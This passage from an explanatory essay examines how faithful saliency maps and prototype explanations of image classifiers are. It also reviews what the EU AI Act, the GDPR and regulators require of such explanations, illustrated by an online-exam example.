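ProtoPNet's display also depends on a heat map. To show where a prototype matched, Chen and colleagues stretch the 7 by 7 grid of similarities over the photograph, as Grad-CAM does with its own grid. To show the prototype itself, they draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 per cent of the stretched values in the training picture it came from. The model uses the similarities in its computation, but the stretching and the rectangle are only for display. A cell's similarity can also depend on parts of the photograph far outside the area the display assigns to that cell.

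### Prototypes that repeat each other

Ten prototypes for a species should describe different parts of the bird, but they can all end up describing the same one. Jia and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse, in which a network's features for all the pictures of a class converge towards a single average late in training. Prototypes trained to match those features then converge too, so an explanation that lists ten matches may include the same part, such as the beak, ten times.

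AMP rules out complete collapse by forcing a class's prototypes to stay at right angles to each other. If $U$ is the matrix whose columns are the prototypes, and each has length one, the condition is

$$U^{\top}U=I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrices that satisfy it form the Stiefel manifold. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be allowed, but (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14) would not, because they point in nearly the same direction. AMP also learns how many prototypes each class needs, typically three for birds and four for cars. Without the right-angle condition, its accuracy on birds fell from 88.4 to 85.2 per cent, and a score for how consistent its explanations were fell from 76.8 to 65.0.

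Prototypes at right angles can still respond to the same part of a bird, so Jia and colleagues add a separate penalty for overlapping heat maps. AMP also loses one of ProtoPNet's advantages, because it doesn't replace its prototypes with real training patches. It illustrates each prototype with a training patch that responds strongly to it, so the patch a user sees plays no part in the class score. In an evaluation with 50 people, AMP got better ratings than ProtoPNet for showing distinct parts and leaving out noise, but the evaluation didn't test whether people could catch AMP's errors.

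### A defence of post-hoc explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations don't reproduce a model's reasoning but denies that this makes them worthless. The reasons human experts give also often differ from how they reached a judgement, yet other people rely on them. Human explanations can also be biased and inspire too much confidence, so the paper argues that holding software to a higher standard is unjustified.

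Hatherley and colleagues also argue that a false account can improve understanding, as idealised models and thought experiments do in science. In the same way, an explanation may help a doctor predict how a model's output would change if the input changed. They cite a user study in which explanations had this effect. A doctor with this functional understanding can better decide how much weight to give the output.

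As evidence that saliency maps have practical benefits, Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw saliency maps with the model's predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the predictions. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This result is better than those of most of the experiments with online workers, and Hatherley and colleagues say more research is needed on when such gains occur.

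They argue that a map can help justify a doctor's decision to accept a diagnosis, although it can't prove that the diagnosis is correct. The doctor would also need what they call institutional explanations, such as who designed the system, how the designers tried to avoid bias, and how reliable the system has been. Software could limit over-reliance by making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before it shows them the model's. More broadly, they object that critics expect one solution to the whole black-box problem, when it is a collection of problems that need different remedies.

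Critics could reply that the comparison with human experts leaves out accountability. Colleagues can question a doctor and discover that the stated reason was not the real one, which they can't do with a heat map. Hatherley and colleagues themselves describe a manager who rejects a proposal, citing a tight budget, but has a different motive. More money wouldn't change that decision, so the stated reason is a poor guide to action. An unfaithful map has the same defect, because changing what it highlights may not change the prediction.

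The comparison with scientific models is also imperfect, because physicists usually know when an idealisation fails, whereas a doctor looking at one map doesn't know whether it is misleading. A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the maps explained anything, since people in Nguyen and colleagues' study did about as well with maps made without the classifier.

Hatherley and colleagues are right that saliency maps can be useful without being perfectly faithful, and that experiments are needed to test whether they are useful. Their argument supports using maps for tasks where a trial has shown a benefit. It gives weaker support for presenting a map to a patient as the reason for a diagnosis, because that use depends on the map being true.

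### Causal explanations with sufficient and necessary pixels

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines explanations that anyone able to run the model can check. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier gives the same label when all other pixels are masked, and necessary if masking the set changes the label. In both cases the set must be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it would meet the condition. A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary.

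Suppose a classifier answers "dog" whenever it detects a snout or an ear. Either one alone is sufficient, but neither is necessary on its own, because one must mask both to change the answer. A single heat map over the snout and the ear would not distinguish what is sufficient from what is necessary.

The method needs no access to the model's internals and takes about six seconds per picture on a ResNet50. In one example, the network labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels alone produced the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A complete explanation gave a confidence of 0.757, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat". To reproduce the original confidence, the explanation had to cover 82 per cent of the picture.

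The guarantee covers one model, one picture and the chosen way of masking. A different mask colour could give a different result, although Kelly and Chockler also define explanations that hold for several masks at once. The smallest sufficient set of pixels is hard to find exactly, so their algorithms approximate it. Kelly and Chockler don't claim that the pixels will make sense to people. A set that is sufficient on its own may also stop producing the same label when more of the picture is added. In a photograph of a ladybird, a small set of pixels produced the right label, but adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changed it to "eft", a young newt.

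### Conformal explainers

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) presents a method for deciding how much of an existing saliency map to keep. The method borrows from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a limit on future errors. For each picture in a calibration set, it finds the highest threshold that keeps enough pixels for the classifier to produce the original label. It then chooses a single threshold low enough for about $1-\epsilon$ of those pictures, or about 900 out of 1,000 when $\epsilon=0.1$. The explanation for a new picture is every pixel whose map value reaches that threshold.

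Their theorem shows that the probability of leaving out a pixel needed to preserve the label is at most $\epsilon$. This bound is an average over pictures, so it doesn't guarantee the same probability for any particular picture. It holds only if new pictures come from the same source as the calibration set and removed pixels are replaced with a fixed value.

The chosen threshold is lower than most pictures need, so the explanation usually keeps extra pixels, and these can change a classifier's answer, as in the ladybird example. The theorem therefore shows that the explanation is likely to contain enough pixels to produce the label, but not that the whole explanation is likely to produce it.

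The guarantee is little evidence that the original map is good, because the calculation accepts any set of pixel scores, even an edge detector's output. A poor map leads to a larger explanation, which could cover the entire picture. Alkhatib and Lowry therefore compare methods by the size of the result as well as by how often it preserves the label. FastSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, did best on both measures among five methods on six datasets. Keeping whole patches worked better than keeping single pixels.

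Both guarantees concern the label the model gave, not the correct one. If a network labels a Labrador as a beagle, some set of pixels is still sufficient for the label "beagle", and that set may well cover the dog's head.

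## What maps can tell citizens and officials, and what the law asks for

Officials, citizens and inspectors need different information about an image classifier, and a saliency map gives each of them only a small part of it. EU law doesn't require saliency maps. The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitle people to information they can understand and use, but neither names an explanation method or sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Critics worry that providers will therefore give explanations that nobody outside the company checks.

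### An exam, a phone and a calculator

Suppose a university uses a classifier to detect forbidden objects in webcam pictures during online exams. The classifier labels one picture "phone", and the examiner must decide whether to fail the student. The student says she was holding a calculator, which the rules allow. The software also produces a saliency map for the label "phone", and the map is bright over her hand.

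The examiner needs to know whether the label is right. The map can direct attention to the hand, but the classifier would probably rely on the same region if it mistook a calculator for a phone. Once the examiner has looked at the hand, the picture is better evidence than the map. If the picture is too blurred to tell, the examiner needs to know how often the classifier mistakes calculators for phones, which only a test on many pictures with known contents can show.

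The student needs to know why she failed and how she could contest the decision. The map shows her which part of the picture to dispute, so she could bring the calculator to her appeal. If the map had marked a poster on the wall behind her, she would have a good reason to question the label. But the map doesn't show how close the scores for "phone" and "calculator" were, what score the university requires before it acts, or whether the examiner had other evidence. It also doesn't show what change to the picture would have changed the label.

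An inspector needs to know how the system performs across thousands of students, for example whether it wrongly accuses students with poor cameras more often. One map is nearly useless for that. Many maps together could expose a spurious feature, as the summaries of zebra pictures exposed a watermark, if the inspector chooses the pictures and makes the maps. But to find out whether the system treats groups differently, the inspector has to count its errors in each group. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali studied this problem in discrimination law in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* (2022). Policy researchers cite the paper for the view that post-hoc methods can't guarantee a model's fairness by themselves.

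### When the provider writes the explanation

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the public administration scholar Madalina Busuioc examines who should answer for decisions like the examiner's. Public bodies mostly use algorithms to inform human decisions, not to replace them, so she argues that the official remains responsible for the outcome and must still give reasons for it. She cites psychological research in which people deferred to automated advice, and warns that such advice can act as a "moral buffer" that makes them feel less responsible. A full account of such a decision has to cover how the software reached its result, which a saliency map explains at most in part, and how the official used that result.

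Busuioc divides accountability into information, explanation and consequences. Those in charge disclose what they did, others question them about it, and somebody corrects the mistakes or imposes a penalty. A failure at one stage undermines the next. Her example is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A Wisconsin judge referred to a COMPAS score when sentencing a man to six years in prison and five of supervision. Neither the court nor the defendant knew how the program had calculated the score, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that this did not violate his right to due process.

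Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue in *Reclaiming transparency* that an explanation from the provider, which leaves the trade secret protected, can make matters worse. They distinguish disclosure, which lets outsiders see the documents, data or source code, from communication, in which the owner of the information describes it in its own words. They write that the European Central Bank resisted releasing raw information and offered structured explanations of its reasoning as a form of transparency. Similarly, a company that supplies a post-hoc explanation can keep its model secret, decide what people learn about it and still appear open. The company has a financial interest in what people learn, and no outsider checks whether the explanation is accurate.

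Saliency maps leave a provider many such choices, including the method, the target class, the baseline and the colour scale. In the example of the greyhound beside a book, one method marked mainly the dog and another only the book. A provider could honestly publish either map and would probably choose the one that looked more sensible. A dishonest provider could even retrain the model so that its maps are misleading but its labels stay nearly the same.

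One objection to disclosure is that no citizen could interpret the millions of numbers in a neural network. Busuioc and colleagues accept that lay people may not understand a disclosed model on their own, but they expect journalists, researchers and campaign groups to examine it for them and publicize any faults. The argument is strong for image classifiers because most of the tests that exposed weak saliency methods need access to the model. Researchers need the weights to randomize them, and occlusion requires running the classifier on altered pictures. Publishing the training data is harder to defend if it consists of photographs of students in their bedrooms.

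Busuioc and colleagues want public bodies to have their own disclosure duties and to require suppliers to give up secrecy as a condition of sale. They quote the Netherlands Court of Audit's finding that ministries had only limited knowledge of the algorithms they had outsourced. They also recommend inherently interpretable models where these perform equally well. Most of the evidence they cite for this recommendation concerns tabular data, and interpretable image models have the weaknesses that the JPEG experiment with ProtoPNet showed.

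### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main transparency duties on high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including software that detects forbidden behaviour in exams. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. In the exam example, the software company is the provider and the university is the deployer.

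Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A saliency map could be part of this, but a provider could also comply without one, by supplying error rates and written guidance, since the article requires only "an appropriate type and degree of transparency".

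Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", which is the closest the Act comes to mentioning saliency maps. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A map that led an examiner to accept more labels without noticing more errors would satisfy the wording on tools but work against the rest of the article.

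Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The student could therefore ask how much the label "phone" counted towards her failing the exam. A heat map alone would hardly answer that, because it describes the classifier's score and not the university's decision.

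Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except safety systems in critical infrastructure, and it allows other laws to restrict the right to an explanation. Software that reads medical scans usually counts as high-risk through product safety law instead, so a patient can't rely on this article to have a misread X-ray explained. Medicine is the field where developers most often propose saliency maps as explanations for professionals.

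Busuioc and colleagues criticised the draft Act for giving individuals no right to information about a system and no way to complain to the authorities that enforce the Act. The final Act added both, but their complaint about unchecked explanations still applies. A deployer's account of the software will often depend on what the provider tells it, and Article 86 contains no procedure for testing whether that account is accurate. The supervising authorities can demand documents and, under certain conditions, source code, but they must keep much of what they learn confidential.

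Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, including those in Articles 13 and 14, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act, but the right it grants has little practical value until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

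### The GDPR and a refused phone contract

Since 2018, the GDPR has required organisations that make automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed over whether this includes an explanation of an individual decision. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) describe the two positions in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Some scholars relied on an introductory passage, recital 71, which mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached. Others replied that recitals are not binding and that the articles guarantee only a general account of how the system works.

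The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

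The words "actually applied" are the closest any of these rules comes to requiring faithfulness. A map that stayed the same when random numbers replaced the model's weights could hardly describe the procedure the model applied. But the Court didn't say how closely an explanation must match the software or who should measure this. The Court's suggestion about different data also fits some methods better than others. An occlusion test could support the statement "without the object in your hand, the label would not have been 'phone'", but a gradient map could not, because it describes the effect of tiny changes in brightness.

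This part of the GDPR mainly concerns decisions that software makes alone. Busuioc points out that most high-stakes public-sector decisions involve a person and so fall outside it. In 2023 the Court narrowed this gap by ruling, in case C-634/21, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might apply to an examiner who approved every label without looking at the pictures. It probably would not apply if the examiner studied each picture, and the student would then have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act.

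A law can be more specific than this. Chung and colleagues describe a US rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 that requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. In their view, the rule works because it covers one narrow activity, and it rules out any black-box model whose main factors the lender can't isolate. A highlighted patch on a photograph would be a poor answer under such a rule, because it marks a location without giving a reason.

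### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

None of these EU provisions uses the word "faithful" or names saliency maps, LIME or SHAP. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, still conclude from the AI Act's text and purpose that an explanation must be faithful and robust. On their reading of Article 86, an explanation has to include every feature that influenced the result and no others. It should also be short and remain stable under small changes. This reading is reasonable, since a false explanation wouldn't help anyone contest a decision, but a court could interpret "clear and meaningful" less strictly.

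They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability, and combined the ratings into a score for each article. For a group of properties $p$, such as robustness, the method's score is a weighted average:

$$w_p=\frac{\sum_{s}\lambda_s\,\text{Score}(s)}{\sum_{s}\lambda_s}$$

Here $\text{Score}(s)$ is the rating for property $s$ divided by 5, and $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a property that the article requires, 0.75 for one it prefers and 0.5 for one it requires in part. The overall score is the unweighted average of the group scores. For example, Anchors explains predictions with short if-then rules. They rate it 1 for stability, which they consider required under Article 86, and 3 for resistance to manipulation, which they consider partly required. Its robustness score is therefore (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5, or 0.33. The table applies the formula to their ratings for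 Article 86.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

LIME never received a rating above 3 for any property. Its score of 0.40 is slightly inflated, because a rating of 1, which means that a method lacks the property, still adds 0.2 to the score.

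The ratings are the weakest part of the calculation. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial estimates, then changed every one after reviewing the literature. They varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and the rankings stayed the same, but this doesn't test whether the ratings are right. They warn that a high score is not proof of compliance.

The perfect score for SHAP's faithfulness also conflicts with its results on pictures. In the tests with planted features, SHAP did best but still gave nearly a third of the credit to irrelevant pixels. Sovrano and colleagues gave the top rating to exact SHAP values and note that approximations can be less faithful. Users of image classifiers generally get an approximation, because exact values require the model's output for every combination of features. A picture cut into only 20 patches has about a million combinations, and for single pixels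 the calculation is impossible. The study covers only methods that work with any type of model, which excludes gradient maps and Grad-CAM, so it doesn't show whether these common kinds of saliency map would satisfy the Act.

### What regulators and policy researchers advise

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) addressed its paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) partly to experts working out how to put the AI Act into practice. In the official summary, the BSI accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models, but it calls their secure and reliable use for assessing AI products and protecting consumers "questionable". The distinction makes sense because a developer explaining a model to a colleague wants to find its faults, while a company explaining a refusal to a customer may prefer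 to hide them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has expressed similar doubts. Its *TechDispatch on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* warns that even providers often can't explain the decisions of systems they built. In a presentation the same year, EDPS (2023) called post-hoc explanations "not a silver bullet" and stressed the importance of the human factor. Neither regulator called for a ban on such explanations.

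In *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) call for stricter rules. They describe post-hoc explanations as "guestimates" and ask governments to define "no-go" zones where organisations may not use them. They also ask governments to consider mandatory audits and certification for high-impact uses, such as health care and criminal justice. In their comparison of methods, they describe gradient-based explanations as sound but incomplete and hard for people to understand.

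Witzel and colleagues have a commercial interest in their argument, since all three work for PolyML, whose method they present as the solution. The method reduces a dataset to the few features that best predict the result, typically three to seven. This could work for loan applications, but no short list of pixels means the same thing in every photograph. Their criticism of post-hoc methods agrees with much of the independent evidence, but their claim that developers can now always build an interpretable model rests mainly on PolyML's own product.

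They praise guidance by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, which distinguishes six types of explanation: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact. A saliency map could contribute to the rationale but would add little to the other five. A student might learn more from being told who reviewed the label and how often the software is wrong than from seeing the map.

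Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reviewed policies in the EU, the US and the UK and recommend that regulation hold the providers of explanations accountable for them. This would address the missing check that Busuioc and colleagues criticise. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) prefer documenting a system's data and design from the start to relying on a good explanation at the end, and suggest datasheets that experts can translate for lay people. In the exam example, a datasheet could show whether the training pictures included any calculators, which a saliency map could not.

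Chung and colleagues predict that if lawmakers leave the standard open, companies will buy or develop explanation tools to reduce their legal risk, whether or not the tools make their systems safer. They expect explanation to become a "box-ticking" exercise. Saliency maps suit this purpose because they are easy to produce and look informative. The prediction is plausible, but they base it on an analysis of laws and incentives, not on data about what companies do.

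### The case for imperfect explanations

A citizen who appeals only has to raise enough doubt for someone to look at the case again, not prove how the classifier works. A map that marks the poster behind the student may be unfaithful, but it gives her a specific question to put to the university, which she might not have otherwise. If the map is misleading, the result is one unnecessary review by a person. On this view, demanding perfect faithfulness would leave people with less information.

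The law offers some support for this position, since the Court in C-203/22 preferred a simple account that people can understand to a complete one that they can't. Hatherley and colleagues likewise defend post-hoc explanations in medicine against the objection that they only approximate a model's reasoning. Busuioc and colleagues object to accessible explanations only when they replace disclosure, so a university could satisfy them by giving the student a map and letting independent researchers test the classifier.

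The argument is weaker when the map marks the expected region. The bright patch over the student's hand gives her nothing to object to, and the university could present it as confirmation that the software had detected a phone. That would strengthen the case against her, even though the map is equally compatible with a mistake. Martens and colleagues warn that poor explanations can create substantial risks, and here the risk would fall on the student, who has less power than the university. A fair rule for appeals might therefore allow a strange map as a reason to reopen a case but never accept a sensible-looking one as evidence that the label was right.

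It is still unknown whether saliency maps help people win justified appeals. The experiments on these maps measured how well people spotted errors, predicted a network's answers or made diagnoses, and none involved an appeal. A Tech Policy Press article on the right to explanation raises the broader question of whether there is reliable evidence that explanations of AI outputs suit the purposes of the GDPR and the AI Act.

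### No documented case of a misleading map

Busuioc and her colleagues discuss serious failures in their work on public accountability, but none of their cases involves saliency maps. In one Dutch case, families suffered from the lack of an explanation rather than from a misleading one. The tax authority checked claims for childcare benefits with a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and the authorities took thousands of children into care. When victims challenged the system, they were told that officials could not access its inputs, and officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

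The COMPAS case also involved a secret method, and COMPAS uses facts about a person, not pictures. Busuioc mentions facial recognition, where higher error rates for minorities could lead to false arrests, but she is concerned with the errors, not with explanations of them. The "heat maps" in her article are police maps of areas where software predicts crime.

The claim that saliency maps mislead officials or citizens in real public decisions is therefore an inference from experiments, such as the one in which maps failed to protect clinicians from biased models. These works don't document an actual case, but they weren't designed to find one, and a misleading map would be hard to detect afterwards. An official who accepted a wrong label because of a map might never learn of the mistake, and the person affected might not know that the official had seen a map.
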